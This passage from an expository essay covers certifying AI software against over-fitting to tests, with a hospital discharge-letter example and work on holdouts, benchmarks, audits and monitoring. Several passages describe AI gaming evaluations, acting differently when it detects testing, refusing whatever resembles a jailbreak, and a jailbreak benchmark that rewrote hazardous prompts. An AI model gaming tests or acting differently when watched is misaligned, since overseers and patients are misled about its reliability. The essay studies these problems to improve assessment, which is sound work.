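AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, already combines most of these incentives. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor decides which agent to submit and which accredited auditor to hire. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC wrote the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate, and sells insurance that the certificate makes available.

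AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, since they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This is a better safeguard than the rating agencies had. It works for losses that the policy covers and that are discovered while the insurer can still trace them to the agent. It does less for a patient who never learns that software left out her blood test, or for a disaster whose losses far exceed the policy's limit.

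Zeltser still considers the certificate useful evidence that someone tested the agent's controls, and advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions and data the audit covered. Because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", a vendor could certify a simple product and let customers assume the certificate covers a more ambitious one.

### The argument over licensed verifiers

Despite these problems, Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) for building AI regulation around private assessors. They say that legislators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while an industry that regulates itself doesn't answer to the public. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Competition would give these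 regulators a reason to find better methods.

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, and he supports a voluntary version. According to Scholl, who opposes it, the government would set safety standards based on outcomes and license verification organisations. A developer who opts in would have to get a certificate from one of them and would receive partial protection from liability in return. A verifier that fails to deliver the required outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman believes this separation would "insulate the facts" from the political choices a government has to make.

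The proposal could reduce over-fitting, because a developer would find it harder to aim at the questions if several verifiers each kept a private test and revised it often than if a regulator published one fixed test for everyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that outside assessors could also reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal reviews and bring in wider expertise, although it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

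Scholl thinks verifiers would do the minimum that the government required and compete on speed and cost, as the rating agencies did. In other industries customers often resist this because they don't want, for example, to own a building that might burn down. He doubts that AI customers would, since much of the possible harm would fall on other people and some buyers might see light oversight as a sign that a company concentrates on its product. He also objects that under Fathom's version a verifier can penalise a client only by dropping it and losing the income, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose real penalties.

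One remedy people have discussed for credit ratings is to assign agencies at random. Scholl believes this would defeat the purpose of Fathom's plan, because verifiers who can't win clients have no commercial reason to develop better tests.

The disagreement is largely about whether a government could recognise a lax verifier soon enough to take away its licence. It probably could for common, visible harms. If chatbots certified by one verifier produced five times as many complaints as those certified by another, officials would know within months.

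Judging verifiers by results would be much harder for rare disasters. Suppose two verifiers each certify 50 systems. The careful firm's systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and the lax firm's have a 5 in 1,000 chance. After five years, there is a 29 per cent chance that none of the lax firm's systems has caused a disaster, and a 22 per cent chance that at least one of the careful firm's has. A regulator who judged by results could easily punish the wrong firm, and by the time there was enough evidence to tell the firms apart, people would have suffered the disasters that certification was meant to prevent.

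Scholl's comparison with credit ratings is therefore strongest for the severe, infrequent risks that concern him most. It is weaker for the discharge-letter software, because a hospital can count that software's mistakes. The comparison also fits California's final law less well than it fit the original bill. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant in court, so a developer gains much less from it than a bank gained from an AAA rating.

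A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers of advanced AI to retain a licensed verification organisation to check their compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in the Jefferson Public Radio report that organisations are more likely to do the bare minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan sees the opposite danger in weak rules, which let companies run tests for show, and both could be right.

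### The auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for the whole process.

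The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clause on outside auditors, who are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what these systems are intended to do. If it designs its monitoring to catch only the crudest hacking attempts, and the monitoring does so reliably, an auditor could truthfully give the monitoring a good report.

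Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

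Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may do this work would probably bring her company business. Her article also praises AIUC-1, for which Schellman was the first accredited auditor. But her main criticism holds up. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the document establishes no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

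The accord sets no pass mark, so nobody can over-fit to it the way a developer over-fits to a benchmark. It can still create false assurance. In a post that The Western Journal reproduces, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the commitments should make people more confident that the labs' technology will do what its makers intend. But an auditor who follows the clause checks the controls around that technology. Those controls could all work as designed while a model misleads its users in a way nobody thought to monitor.

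## How to build a test that is hard to over-fit

In the discharge-letter example, gaming raised an unfit system's chance of passing from 2.6 to about 40 per cent, and buyers who didn't know this trusted the certificate too much. An assessor can lower that chance by changing how she picks the letters, what she tells applicants and how she combines the scores. Each change makes some kinds of over-fitting harder but has a drawback.

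### Hidden letters and fresh letters

Keeping the 200 letters secret stops a developer from training on the answers, but an unfit system can still pass by luck. If a developer tests twenty unfit versions and their errors are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

Suppose the assessor then tests the winner again on 200 new letters. Its luck doesn't carry over, so its chance of passing is again about 2.6 per cent. The developer's overall chance of getting a certificate this way drops from 40 per cent to about 1 per cent.

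This works only with a limit on attempts. If the developer could take twenty official tests, each with new letters, she would again have a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. She could use the same version every time, because each new set gives it another chance to pass by luck.

A second test also fails more good systems. A system with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent passes a single test about 56 per cent of the time, but passes two in a row only about 31 per cent of the time. The assessor can avoid this by publishing practice letters for developers to use in choosing among their versions, and holding one official test on new letters.

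If two doctors each spend 20 minutes marking a letter, a new set of 200 takes 133 hours of their time. Reusing the set would save this time, but a developer who runs the software on her own servers can keep copies of the letters. The assessing organization could run the software on its own machines, if the developer will hand it over, or retire each letter after one use.

Some benchmarks get new material from a source that keeps producing it. *Beyond the leaderboard*, by Brodsky, describes LiveXiv, which IBM updates every month with charts and tables from newly posted scientific papers. A model can't have memorised a chart drawn after its training ended. Brodsky writes for IBM and gives no figures on how much the updates help, but the principle is sound. A hospital could apply it by testing software on last month's letters.

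Another option is to have a program generate the items. Designers of tests for people have long worried that candidates will see the questions in advance or get coaching on the format. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue that these problems are worse with AI, and recommend generated scenarios and questions that adapt to earlier answers. Generated items take little work to produce, but they may be less varied than they look. A program with 50 letter templates and 1,000 drug names can produce at least 50,000 letters, but these may pose few new problems for a developer who has learned to handle the 50 templates.

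Testing on new letters from the same wards also doesn't show how a system would perform on letters from the children's ward, and a developer can still neglect anything that isn't scored. If the letters look artificial, the system may recognise that it is being tested.

### Telling developers less

A developer can learn a secret test from its scores, so an assessor who has to reuse items should reveal as little as possible. Machine-learning competitions with a public leaderboard have the same problem. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simple rule for what the leaderboard should show:

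1. Choose a step size, such as five percentage points.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden items, without showing the result.
3. If it beats the contestant's best displayed score by more than the step, display the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

Suppose a developer's best displayed score is 80 per cent. A version that scores 83 leaves the display at 80, and one that scores 86 moves it to 85. Changing one answer at a time now fails almost completely, because one answer out of 200 moves the score by only half a point. The displayed score can rise at most about twenty times, however often she submits.

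Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score stays close to the true success rate of the best version so far. For n hidden items, k submissions and a step of η, the probability that the two differ by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1)

The error bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, so a contestant gains very little by submitting more often. On an ordinary leaderboard, 100 times as many submissions can make the worst-case error ten times as large.

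The guarantee is weak for small tests, though. With 20 submissions and the best step size, it ensures at 95 per cent confidence only that the displayed score is within about 53 percentage points of the true score for a 200-item test, and within about 14 points for a 10,000-item test.

The formula covers the worst case, and the Ladder did much better than that in an experiment. Blum and Hardt attacked a simulated leaderboard by taking a majority vote of random guesses that had happened to score well. With 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon gave the combined answers scores far above chance, although they were no better than chance on new items. The Ladder's scores stayed about as close to the true accuracy as random variation allowed.

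For this experiment they used a version that sets its own step size. It displays a new score only if the improvement is larger than its estimated random error. Suppose two versions of the discharge-letter software get different results on 30 of the 200 letters. The developer sees a new score only if the new version does better on at least 18 of those 30. If it does better on 17, she sees no change, even if the improvement is real.

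That drawback seems small. When Blum and Hardt applied the rule to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, only a few of the top ten changed places, and the changes were not statistically significant.

A contestant with several accounts can get around the rule. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A certifier at least knows which companies are applying, but may not know which of them share their results.

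Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a different method, the reusable holdout. It needs a practice set that the developer can see and a hidden set that she can't. When she asks how well a version does, the assessor follows these steps:

1. Calculate the version's score on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, report the practice score, which the developer already knows.
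3. If they are far apart, report the hidden score with a little random noise added, and take one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The assessor also adds noise to the threshold for "close", so that the developer can't locate it exactly. The developer learns something new about the hidden items only when her version has over-fitted to the practice set, and each time this happens it uses up part of the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that all the answers are probably accurate until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them involve over-fitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of over-fitted versions the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the hidden set.

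The proof also requires far more items than any assessor has. The theorem requires about 4.5 million hidden items to guarantee 20 answers accurate to within five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that tighter calculations are possible, but a committee with 200 letters can use only the idea, without the theorem's guarantee.

For a certificate, it's simpler to report only pass or fail. A developer who has failed nine times has learned only that, so she could have decided in advance what to submit tenth. Her twenty submissions are therefore equivalent to a list fixed before she received any results. If none of them has a true rate above 85 per cent, the chance that any passes is at most 20 × 2.55 per cent, or 51 per cent, however she chooses them. With three submissions, it is at most 7.7 per cent.

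Reporting only pass or fail prevents a developer from learning the test, and capping attempts limits her chance of passing by luck. But an honest developer who fails doesn't find out what to fix, so the assessor can help by giving detailed feedback on the practice letters.

### Testing each letter twice

A paired test uses each letter twice, once in its original form and once with a change that shouldn't matter. The assessor might reorder the paragraphs or replace a drug with a similar one. She then reports

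gap = score on the originals − score on the altered letters

A large gap suggests that the software has memorised answers or relies on accidental features of the originals.

Suppose the system gets 180 of the 200 original letters right and 160 of the altered ones. Altering the letters turns 26 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points. Two separate sets of 200 letters with the same scores would give a margin of about 6.9 points. Pairing is more precise because it compares each letter with its own altered version.

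A gap may appear because the altered letters are harder, as the changed programming tasks may have been. Giving both versions to a few doctors would help show whether the altered ones are harder. Software that gets half of each version right has no gap but is not competent, so the assessor should publish both scores along with the gap. If developers know which alterations to expect, they can train for those and remain weak on others.

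### A minimum mark for each part of the work

Suppose the software scores 98 per cent for listing medication changes, 97 for not contradicting the letter and 75 for putting urgent blood tests first. Its average is 90, so it would pass a standard that required only that average, even though it fails to put urgent blood tests first in a quarter of cases. It would fail a standard that required at least 90 on each measure.

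Minimum marks also change what developers work on. If the marks are averaged, a developer can make up for low marks on the urgent tests by improving whatever is easiest. With separate minimums, she can't pass until the urgent tests reach 90, however many points she gains on medication changes.

Requiring a system to pass all three measures also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. Suppose its true rate is 92 per cent on each measure, and each measure has 200 items and a pass mark of 180. It would pass any one measure about 88 per cent of the time but, if its errors are independent, all three only about 67 per cent of the time. With 2,000 items for each measure and the same 90 per cent pass mark, it would almost always pass, but there would be ten times as many items to mark.

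*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes such a rule for deciding whether an AI system may operate in a particular country and field. Its AI Deployment Authorisation Score gives a system five marks out of 100, for risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. By default, a system in a high-risk use must reach the threshold on every mark. Where safety is at stake, the lower end of each mark's margin of error must also reach it. In the 200-letter example, a similar precaution would raise the pass mark from 180 to 188.

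This is one author's design, not evidence that such a rule works. Saparning also mistakenly defines the risk mark as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system gets a higher mark and clears the threshold more easily. The externality mark has the same problem. A regulator who automated the rule as written would refuse the safest systems. Reversing the two scales would fix this.

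### Measuring abilities instead of test scores

A score on one benchmark depends on that benchmark's mix of questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents ADeLe, a method meant to measure abilities that apply across many tests.

The researchers started by rating questions. Written guidelines define levels 0 to 5 for each of 18 demands a question can make, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A simple sum gets a low rating for quantitative reasoning and an Olympiad proof gets a high one. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the guidelines, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. The collection has 16,108 rated questions from 20 existing benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

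The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's logical reasoning, for example, they used only the questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level than logical reasoning. They plotted the share the model got right at each level and drew a falling curve through the points. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

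This definition matters for a certificate, because a model with an ability of 4 gets only about half the level-4 questions right. Suppose its chance of success at level L is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.5 × (L − 4)))

It then reaches 90 per cent only on questions rated about 2.5 or lower. A hospital that read "ability 4" as "can handle level 4" would badly overestimate the system.

To predict a model's results on a new task, someone first rates the task's questions. A separate program, trained on the model's past results, then uses those ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer each question correctly. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that these predictions are about 88 per cent accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. If this means the share of correct predictions, it is good but less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so a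 program that always predicted success for it would have been right 71 per cent of the time.

The paper's supplement shows how well a simpler version, which uses only six of the ratings, works on unfamiliar material. The score is how often the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

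| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.814 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.815 | 0.777 | 0.737 |

The predictions are worse on new benchmarks but still much better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues say the full set of ratings generally does slightly better.

An assessor could use this to check for over-fitting, because software that does much better on a public test than its profile predicts may have memorised the questions. The ratings would also help her tell whether a new set of letters is harder than the old one. Engstrom and colleagues needed 40 opinions per picture to make that comparison for ImageNet.

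However, the ratings miss some kinds of failure. Two wordings of the same request would usually get the same ratings even if the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. Zhou and colleagues also study only what models can do, not whether they are safe. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reports that the researchers believe their method addresses over-fitting to particular benchmarks. That is plausible for the models they studied, because developers couldn't have aimed at scales that didn't exist yet, but it could change if a certificate depended on the profile.

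### AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, already combines several of these ideas. The nonprofit MLCommons develops it with the AI Verify Foundation. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and specialised advice on topics such as health. A group of specialised language models labels each response as breaking the rules or not, and people check a small share of the labels. The chatbot gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent.

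The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts for each language it supports, split between a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can prepare on the practice prompts without seeing the official ones. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so the benchmark misses harm that builds up over a conversation. Ghosh and colleagues state that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

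MLCommons also has a paired test, which compares a system's responses with and without jailbreaks, prompts written to get round the system's safeguards. Version 1.0, published in October 2026, is the first to carry out the whole procedure, and it uses version 1.4 of AILuminate as its baseline. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight systems 264 hazardous prompts, both as written and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. The researchers chose the prompts partly by how several systems had responded to them, so neither rate estimates how often these systems are unsafe in ordinary use.

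The gap differed greatly between smaller and larger systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones. If the overall average counts all eight systems equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

That might mean a system has learned to resist manipulation, but Maple and colleagues suggest other explanations. The system may not have understood the rewritten prompt, or the automatic judges may have made mistakes, such as their tendency in this study to mark safe responses as unsafe. A system may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. That would be over-fitting to the attacks, and a new kind of attack might still succeed. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores,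 because a system that does nothing would get a perfect safety score.

### Objections and replies

Developers can't easily contest the results of a secret test. If 5 per cent of the hidden letters had a wrong answer in the marking scheme, software that handles 94 per cent of letters correctly would score about 89 per cent and fail, and its developer couldn't show why. Researchers found many of the faults in programming benchmarks because they could read the tasks.

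MLCommons withholds the attack prompts from the public and reserves the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. A certifier could similarly let an independent reviewer examine disputed letters, and publish each set after retiring it. Developers could then find mistakes in old tests and demand corrections, though a company that failed unfairly might have lost months of sales by then.

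Changing the test also makes results harder to compare over time. If last year's applicants averaged 90 per cent and this year's average 86, the software may be worse or the letters harder. To check, the assessor can run an unchanged reference system on both sets. If it scores 88 on the old letters and 84 on the new ones, the new set appears to be four points harder. But with 200 letters in each set, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points either way, so she would need many more letters to confirm it. She must also choose a reference system whose developer never tuned it to the old set, or she will mistake its over-fitting for a change in difficulty. Still, a score that is hard to compare with last year's may be more useful to a buyer than a comparable one that developers have learned to inflate.

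The objection that developers can game several measures as well as one is harder to answer. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics invite gaming, and a larger set of metrics can still be fixed. Adding metrics also doesn't help with risks that nobody has thought of. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 33 searched for new forms of known risks and only two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. They recommend automated searches for failures and a way for outsiders to submit failures for inclusion in later versions of a benchmark.

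Extra measures help most when over-fitting to one lowers the score on another. For example, a chatbot that refuses everything will pass five more sets of dangerous requests but fail a set of harmless ones.

An assessor can also keep developers uncertain about which measures will count. If she publishes ten measures and scores each developer's system on three drawn at random, a developer who neglected one measure would be scored on it 30 per cent of the time, and one who neglected five would be scored on at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time. The assessor would pay to run three measures instead of ten. But she would often miss the neglect of a single measure, and she would always miss the neglect of anything outside the ten.

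## How to limit, renew and supervise a certificate

A hospital's buyer usually sees only the certificate, perhaps months after the test, so the assessor has to state the test's limits on the certificate. Someone also has to notice when the certificate no longer describes the software, and someone has to check the assessor.

### What the certificate should say

Suppose version 3.2 of the discharge-letter software gets 180 of 200 fresh letters right, exactly the pass mark. An assessor who claimed only what the test showed might write:

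> This certificate covers version 3.2 of the software, with the model, instructions and settings listed in the annex. We tested it once, on 14 September 2026, on 200 letters that the developer had not seen, drawn at random from those written in August on the adult wards of three named hospitals. In 180 of the 200 summaries, the software listed every medication change and contradicted nothing in the letter. The pass mark was 180. For letters like these, the result supports a success rate of about 86 per cent or more, at 95 per cent confidence. As many as one summary in seven may contain an error, so a doctor should check medication changes against the letter. We did not test letters from children's wards, whether summaries put urgent blood tests first, or whether the software behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. This certificate expires on 30 September 2027. It lapses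 earlier if the vendor changes anything in the annex except under an agreed plan, if the hospital adopts a new letter template or laboratory system, or if 18 or more of 100 summaries in a monthly check contain errors and a second check confirms this.

A vendor would rather print "certified 90 per cent accurate", which is true of the 200 letters but doesn't measure accuracy on the next 200. If one assessor mentions the one summary in seven and a competitor doesn't, vendors will hire the competitor, so a regulator would have to require the same statements from every assessor.

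The conditions for lapsing follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The paper warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

The expiry date limits the harm from changes that nobody notices. For example, the vendor may rent its language model from another company, which could alter the model without telling anyone. A shorter term limits the harm further but costs more. At £30,000 an assessment, renewing every quarter would cost £120,000 a year.

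### Checking the software in use

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with specialists from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It also reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort the results into six kinds of monitoring. A hospital could check whether the summaries are still accurate (functionality), whether the service stays available (operations), whether doctors understand what they read (human factors), whether someone could plant misleading text in a letter (security), and whether the software still complies with the law. The sixth kind covers large-scale effects on people, such as family doctors losing the habit of reading whole letters.

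The monthly check in the invented certificate monitors functionality. A doctor marks 100 summaries chosen at random from that month's work, and 18 or more errors trigger an alarm. If the software still gets 90 per cent right, this will happen by chance in about one month in 100. If its true rate has fallen to 80 per cent, the check has a 73 per cent chance of catching the fall in the first month and a 93 per cent chance within two months. For a fall to 85 per cent, the chance is only 24 per cent each month.

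Over a year, unchanged software has about an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so the certificate requires a second check on 100 more letters. That check clears unchanged software 99 times in 100, but about a quarter of the time it also wrongly clears software that has fallen to 80 per cent. At 20 minutes a letter, each check takes a doctor 33 hours.

These checks have two advantages over another official test. They use letters from the hospital's own wards, including any wards the assessor left out. The doctor also marks summaries that the software has already written for real patients, so there is no test for the software to detect.

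A monthly sample of 100 letters will usually miss rare, serious errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 letters would appear in about one monthly check in 100, so the hospital also needs incident reports, which depend on someone noticing the error. A family doctor can't report that a summary left out a blood test unless she reads the original letter or the patient falls ill.

People at the workshops described many practical obstacles to monitoring. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," and others didn't know what should happen after someone finds an anomaly. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and checking real records can expose private information. Companies also feel competitive pressure to spend less on oversight. A certificate can resolve some of these problems for one product by stating who checks it, what counts as an error and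 what happens when one is found. But NIST (2026) still lists how often to monitor, and how monitoring relates to auditing, as open questions. Rao and colleagues collected experts' views and did not measure how many failures monitoring catches.

Monitoring also achieves little unless someone can act on it. The assessor could suspend the certificate after the first failed check and withdraw it after the second. It could record both actions in a public register, since the vendor may be slow to remove the certification logo from its website. The hospital would need enough staff to manage without the software in the meantime.

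### Updates agreed in advance

If every change voids the certificate, the vendor has a reason to hold back repairs. The FDA deals with this problem in medical devices by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should have three parts. For the discharge-letter software they might look like this:

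1. The description of modifications states what the vendor intends to change, for example by retraining the software on letters from children's wards.
2. The modification protocol states how she will develop, test and release the change, with criteria fixed in advance. She might have to get 180 of 200 new children's letters right without doing worse on adult ones.
3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, and how she will limit the risks.

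The FDA reviews the plan when it reviews the device. Once it has authorised the planned changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application, as long as she follows the protocol. The repair from the earlier example was worth £40,000 but cost £55,000, made up of £5,000 for writing it, £30,000 for the assessment and £20,000 in sales lost during the wait. If agreed tests costing £8,000 replaced the assessment and the vendor no longer had to wait, the total would be £13,000, and she would release the repair.

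FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance recommends the same three parts. The guidance only makes recommendations, but an authorised plan is legally binding. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, for instance by releasing an update that missed the agreed criteria, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

A plan works only for changes the vendor can foresee. It wouldn't cover a repair to a fault she discovers after release unless she had described that kind of repair in advance. Under the plan, she also runs the tests herself, so it should limit how many versions of an update she may try.

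If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lose ten points, so the vendor should compare every update with the version that the assessor originally tested. The FDA has a similar rule for a new device whose maker relies on its resemblance to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version authorised before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a later application.

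### Reviewing the test itself

Under the FDA's plans, the device changes while the acceptance criteria stay as agreed, so the plans aren't quite the self-revising evaluation framework that Gasser and colleagues describe. They also write that the FDA requires the plans from deployers, but the agency recommends them to manufacturers. Their own proposal goes further than the plans, since it would require the test itself to be revalidated at intervals.

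One proposal is for a standing body to review whether each metric still measures what it was meant to measure. It would watch for four warning signs: scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale, shrinking differences among the best systems, test answers that turn up in training data, and test results that improve while results in use do not. It would rely on several measures and on evaluators with different incentives. Under a sunset clause, a benchmark would become invalid unless someone had revalidated it.

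They use an idea from the management theorist Chris Argyris to explain why replacing a test isn't enough once developers have over-fitted to it. Suppose developers have over-fitted to the 200 letters, and an assessor writes 200 new ones. She is correcting the test within its existing assumptions, which Argyris called single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, she would also ask why anyone thought the percentage of faultless summaries was an adequate measure, and might notice that nobody had counted urgent blood tests.

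The first two signs are ambiguous, because scores also rise and bunch together when every system has become good. Leaked answers show that a problem exists but not how large it is. The comparison with results in use is the most informative of the four, and the monthly checks would provide the data for it.

Even then, the reviewer has to choose the right statistic, because the correlation among certified systems alone might lead them to scrap a good test. Suppose that test scores and success in use have a correlation of 0.7 among all applicants. Certified systems have all passed, so their scores vary less. If their scores have a third of the spread of all applicants' scores, and the relationship is linear, the correlation among them will be only about 0.31, even if nobody has gamed the test.

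The average gap between test and use is easier to interpret. Suppose certified systems averaged 93 per cent in the test and 92 in use during the first year, but 95 and 86 in the third. Either developers have tuned their systems to the test or the hospitals' letters have become harder. Running an unchanged older version on the new letters would help to tell which.

A sunset clause is useful because, without one, a bad test stays in force until someone abolishes it. But the clause also gives vendors who dislike a good test a chance to end it by delaying the review. A regulator could reduce that incentive by keeping the old test in force for six months after its expiry date if the review is late.

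### Is decay inevitable?

Gasser and colleagues argue that "all metrics decay under sufficient optimization pressure". The word "sufficient" makes this hard to refute, because whenever a metric holds up, one can say the pressure was too low. They also say that theory requires AI benchmarks to decay, which is too strong. In some mathematical models of Goodhart's law, performance on the real goal keeps improving however hard people optimise for the measure. Whether this happens depends on how the measure's errors behave.

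The measurements are also mixed. Kaggle contestants barely over-fitted, while one language model recited nearly all of a public benchmark and most of Kentucky's gains in mathematics did not appear on an independent test. Decay is therefore common, especially when the answers are public or the stakes are high, but its speed varies greatly. A regulator can't decide from the claim that decay is inevitable whether to review a test after six months or ten years. She could begin with a year and lengthen the interval as long as the gap between test results and performance in use stays small.

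A test can also stop being useful to buyers without decaying in this sense. When nearly every car passes a crash test, the rating no longer helps anyone choose between cars, but a pass may still be good evidence of protection in that kind of crash.

Their second claim, that better tests alone can't solve the problem, is more convincing. New letters won't make a vendor care about a ward that nobody tests, or make an assessor strict. But one of their examples counts against the claim. The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1990 with a mirror misshapen by just over two microns, because the instruments used to check it were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check. A second, properly calibrated test would have caught the flaw before launch.

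Gasser and colleagues accept that monitoring after release may become less reliable over time, like any other measurement, and the same must be true of reviews by their standing body. Another layer of checks still helps if it is harder to game than the one below it. For example, a vendor who doesn't know which real summaries a doctor will mark can do little except produce good summaries.

### Auditors whom the client can't choose

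Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hire and pay the auditors. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But some audits sold for as little as 200 to 300 dollars, less than the usual cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors presumably took no complete readings.

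Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked half the plants in each region at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
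- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency revisited a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate these visits showed his readings to be.

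The other plants stayed under the old system, and the researchers also arranged unannounced visits there to check the ordinary reports. In that group, 29 per cent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, less common. Auditors reported pollution readings 50 to 70 per cent higher than in the other group. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others, so the improvement didn't come from employing more honest people.

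About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that the plants' average pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and it was now likely to find out which plants those were.

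This is encouraging for a fixed standard. The legal limit was public and stayed the same, and plants reduced their emissions once auditors measured honestly. But a pollution reading is close to what the regulator cares about, while the percentage of correct summaries is a less direct measure of what a hospital cares about, even when the assessor is honest.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say which mattered most, although they have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They caution that the result may not hold in other industries or countries. The experiment also doesn't show whether assigned assessors would invent better tests, because people already knew how to sample pollution.

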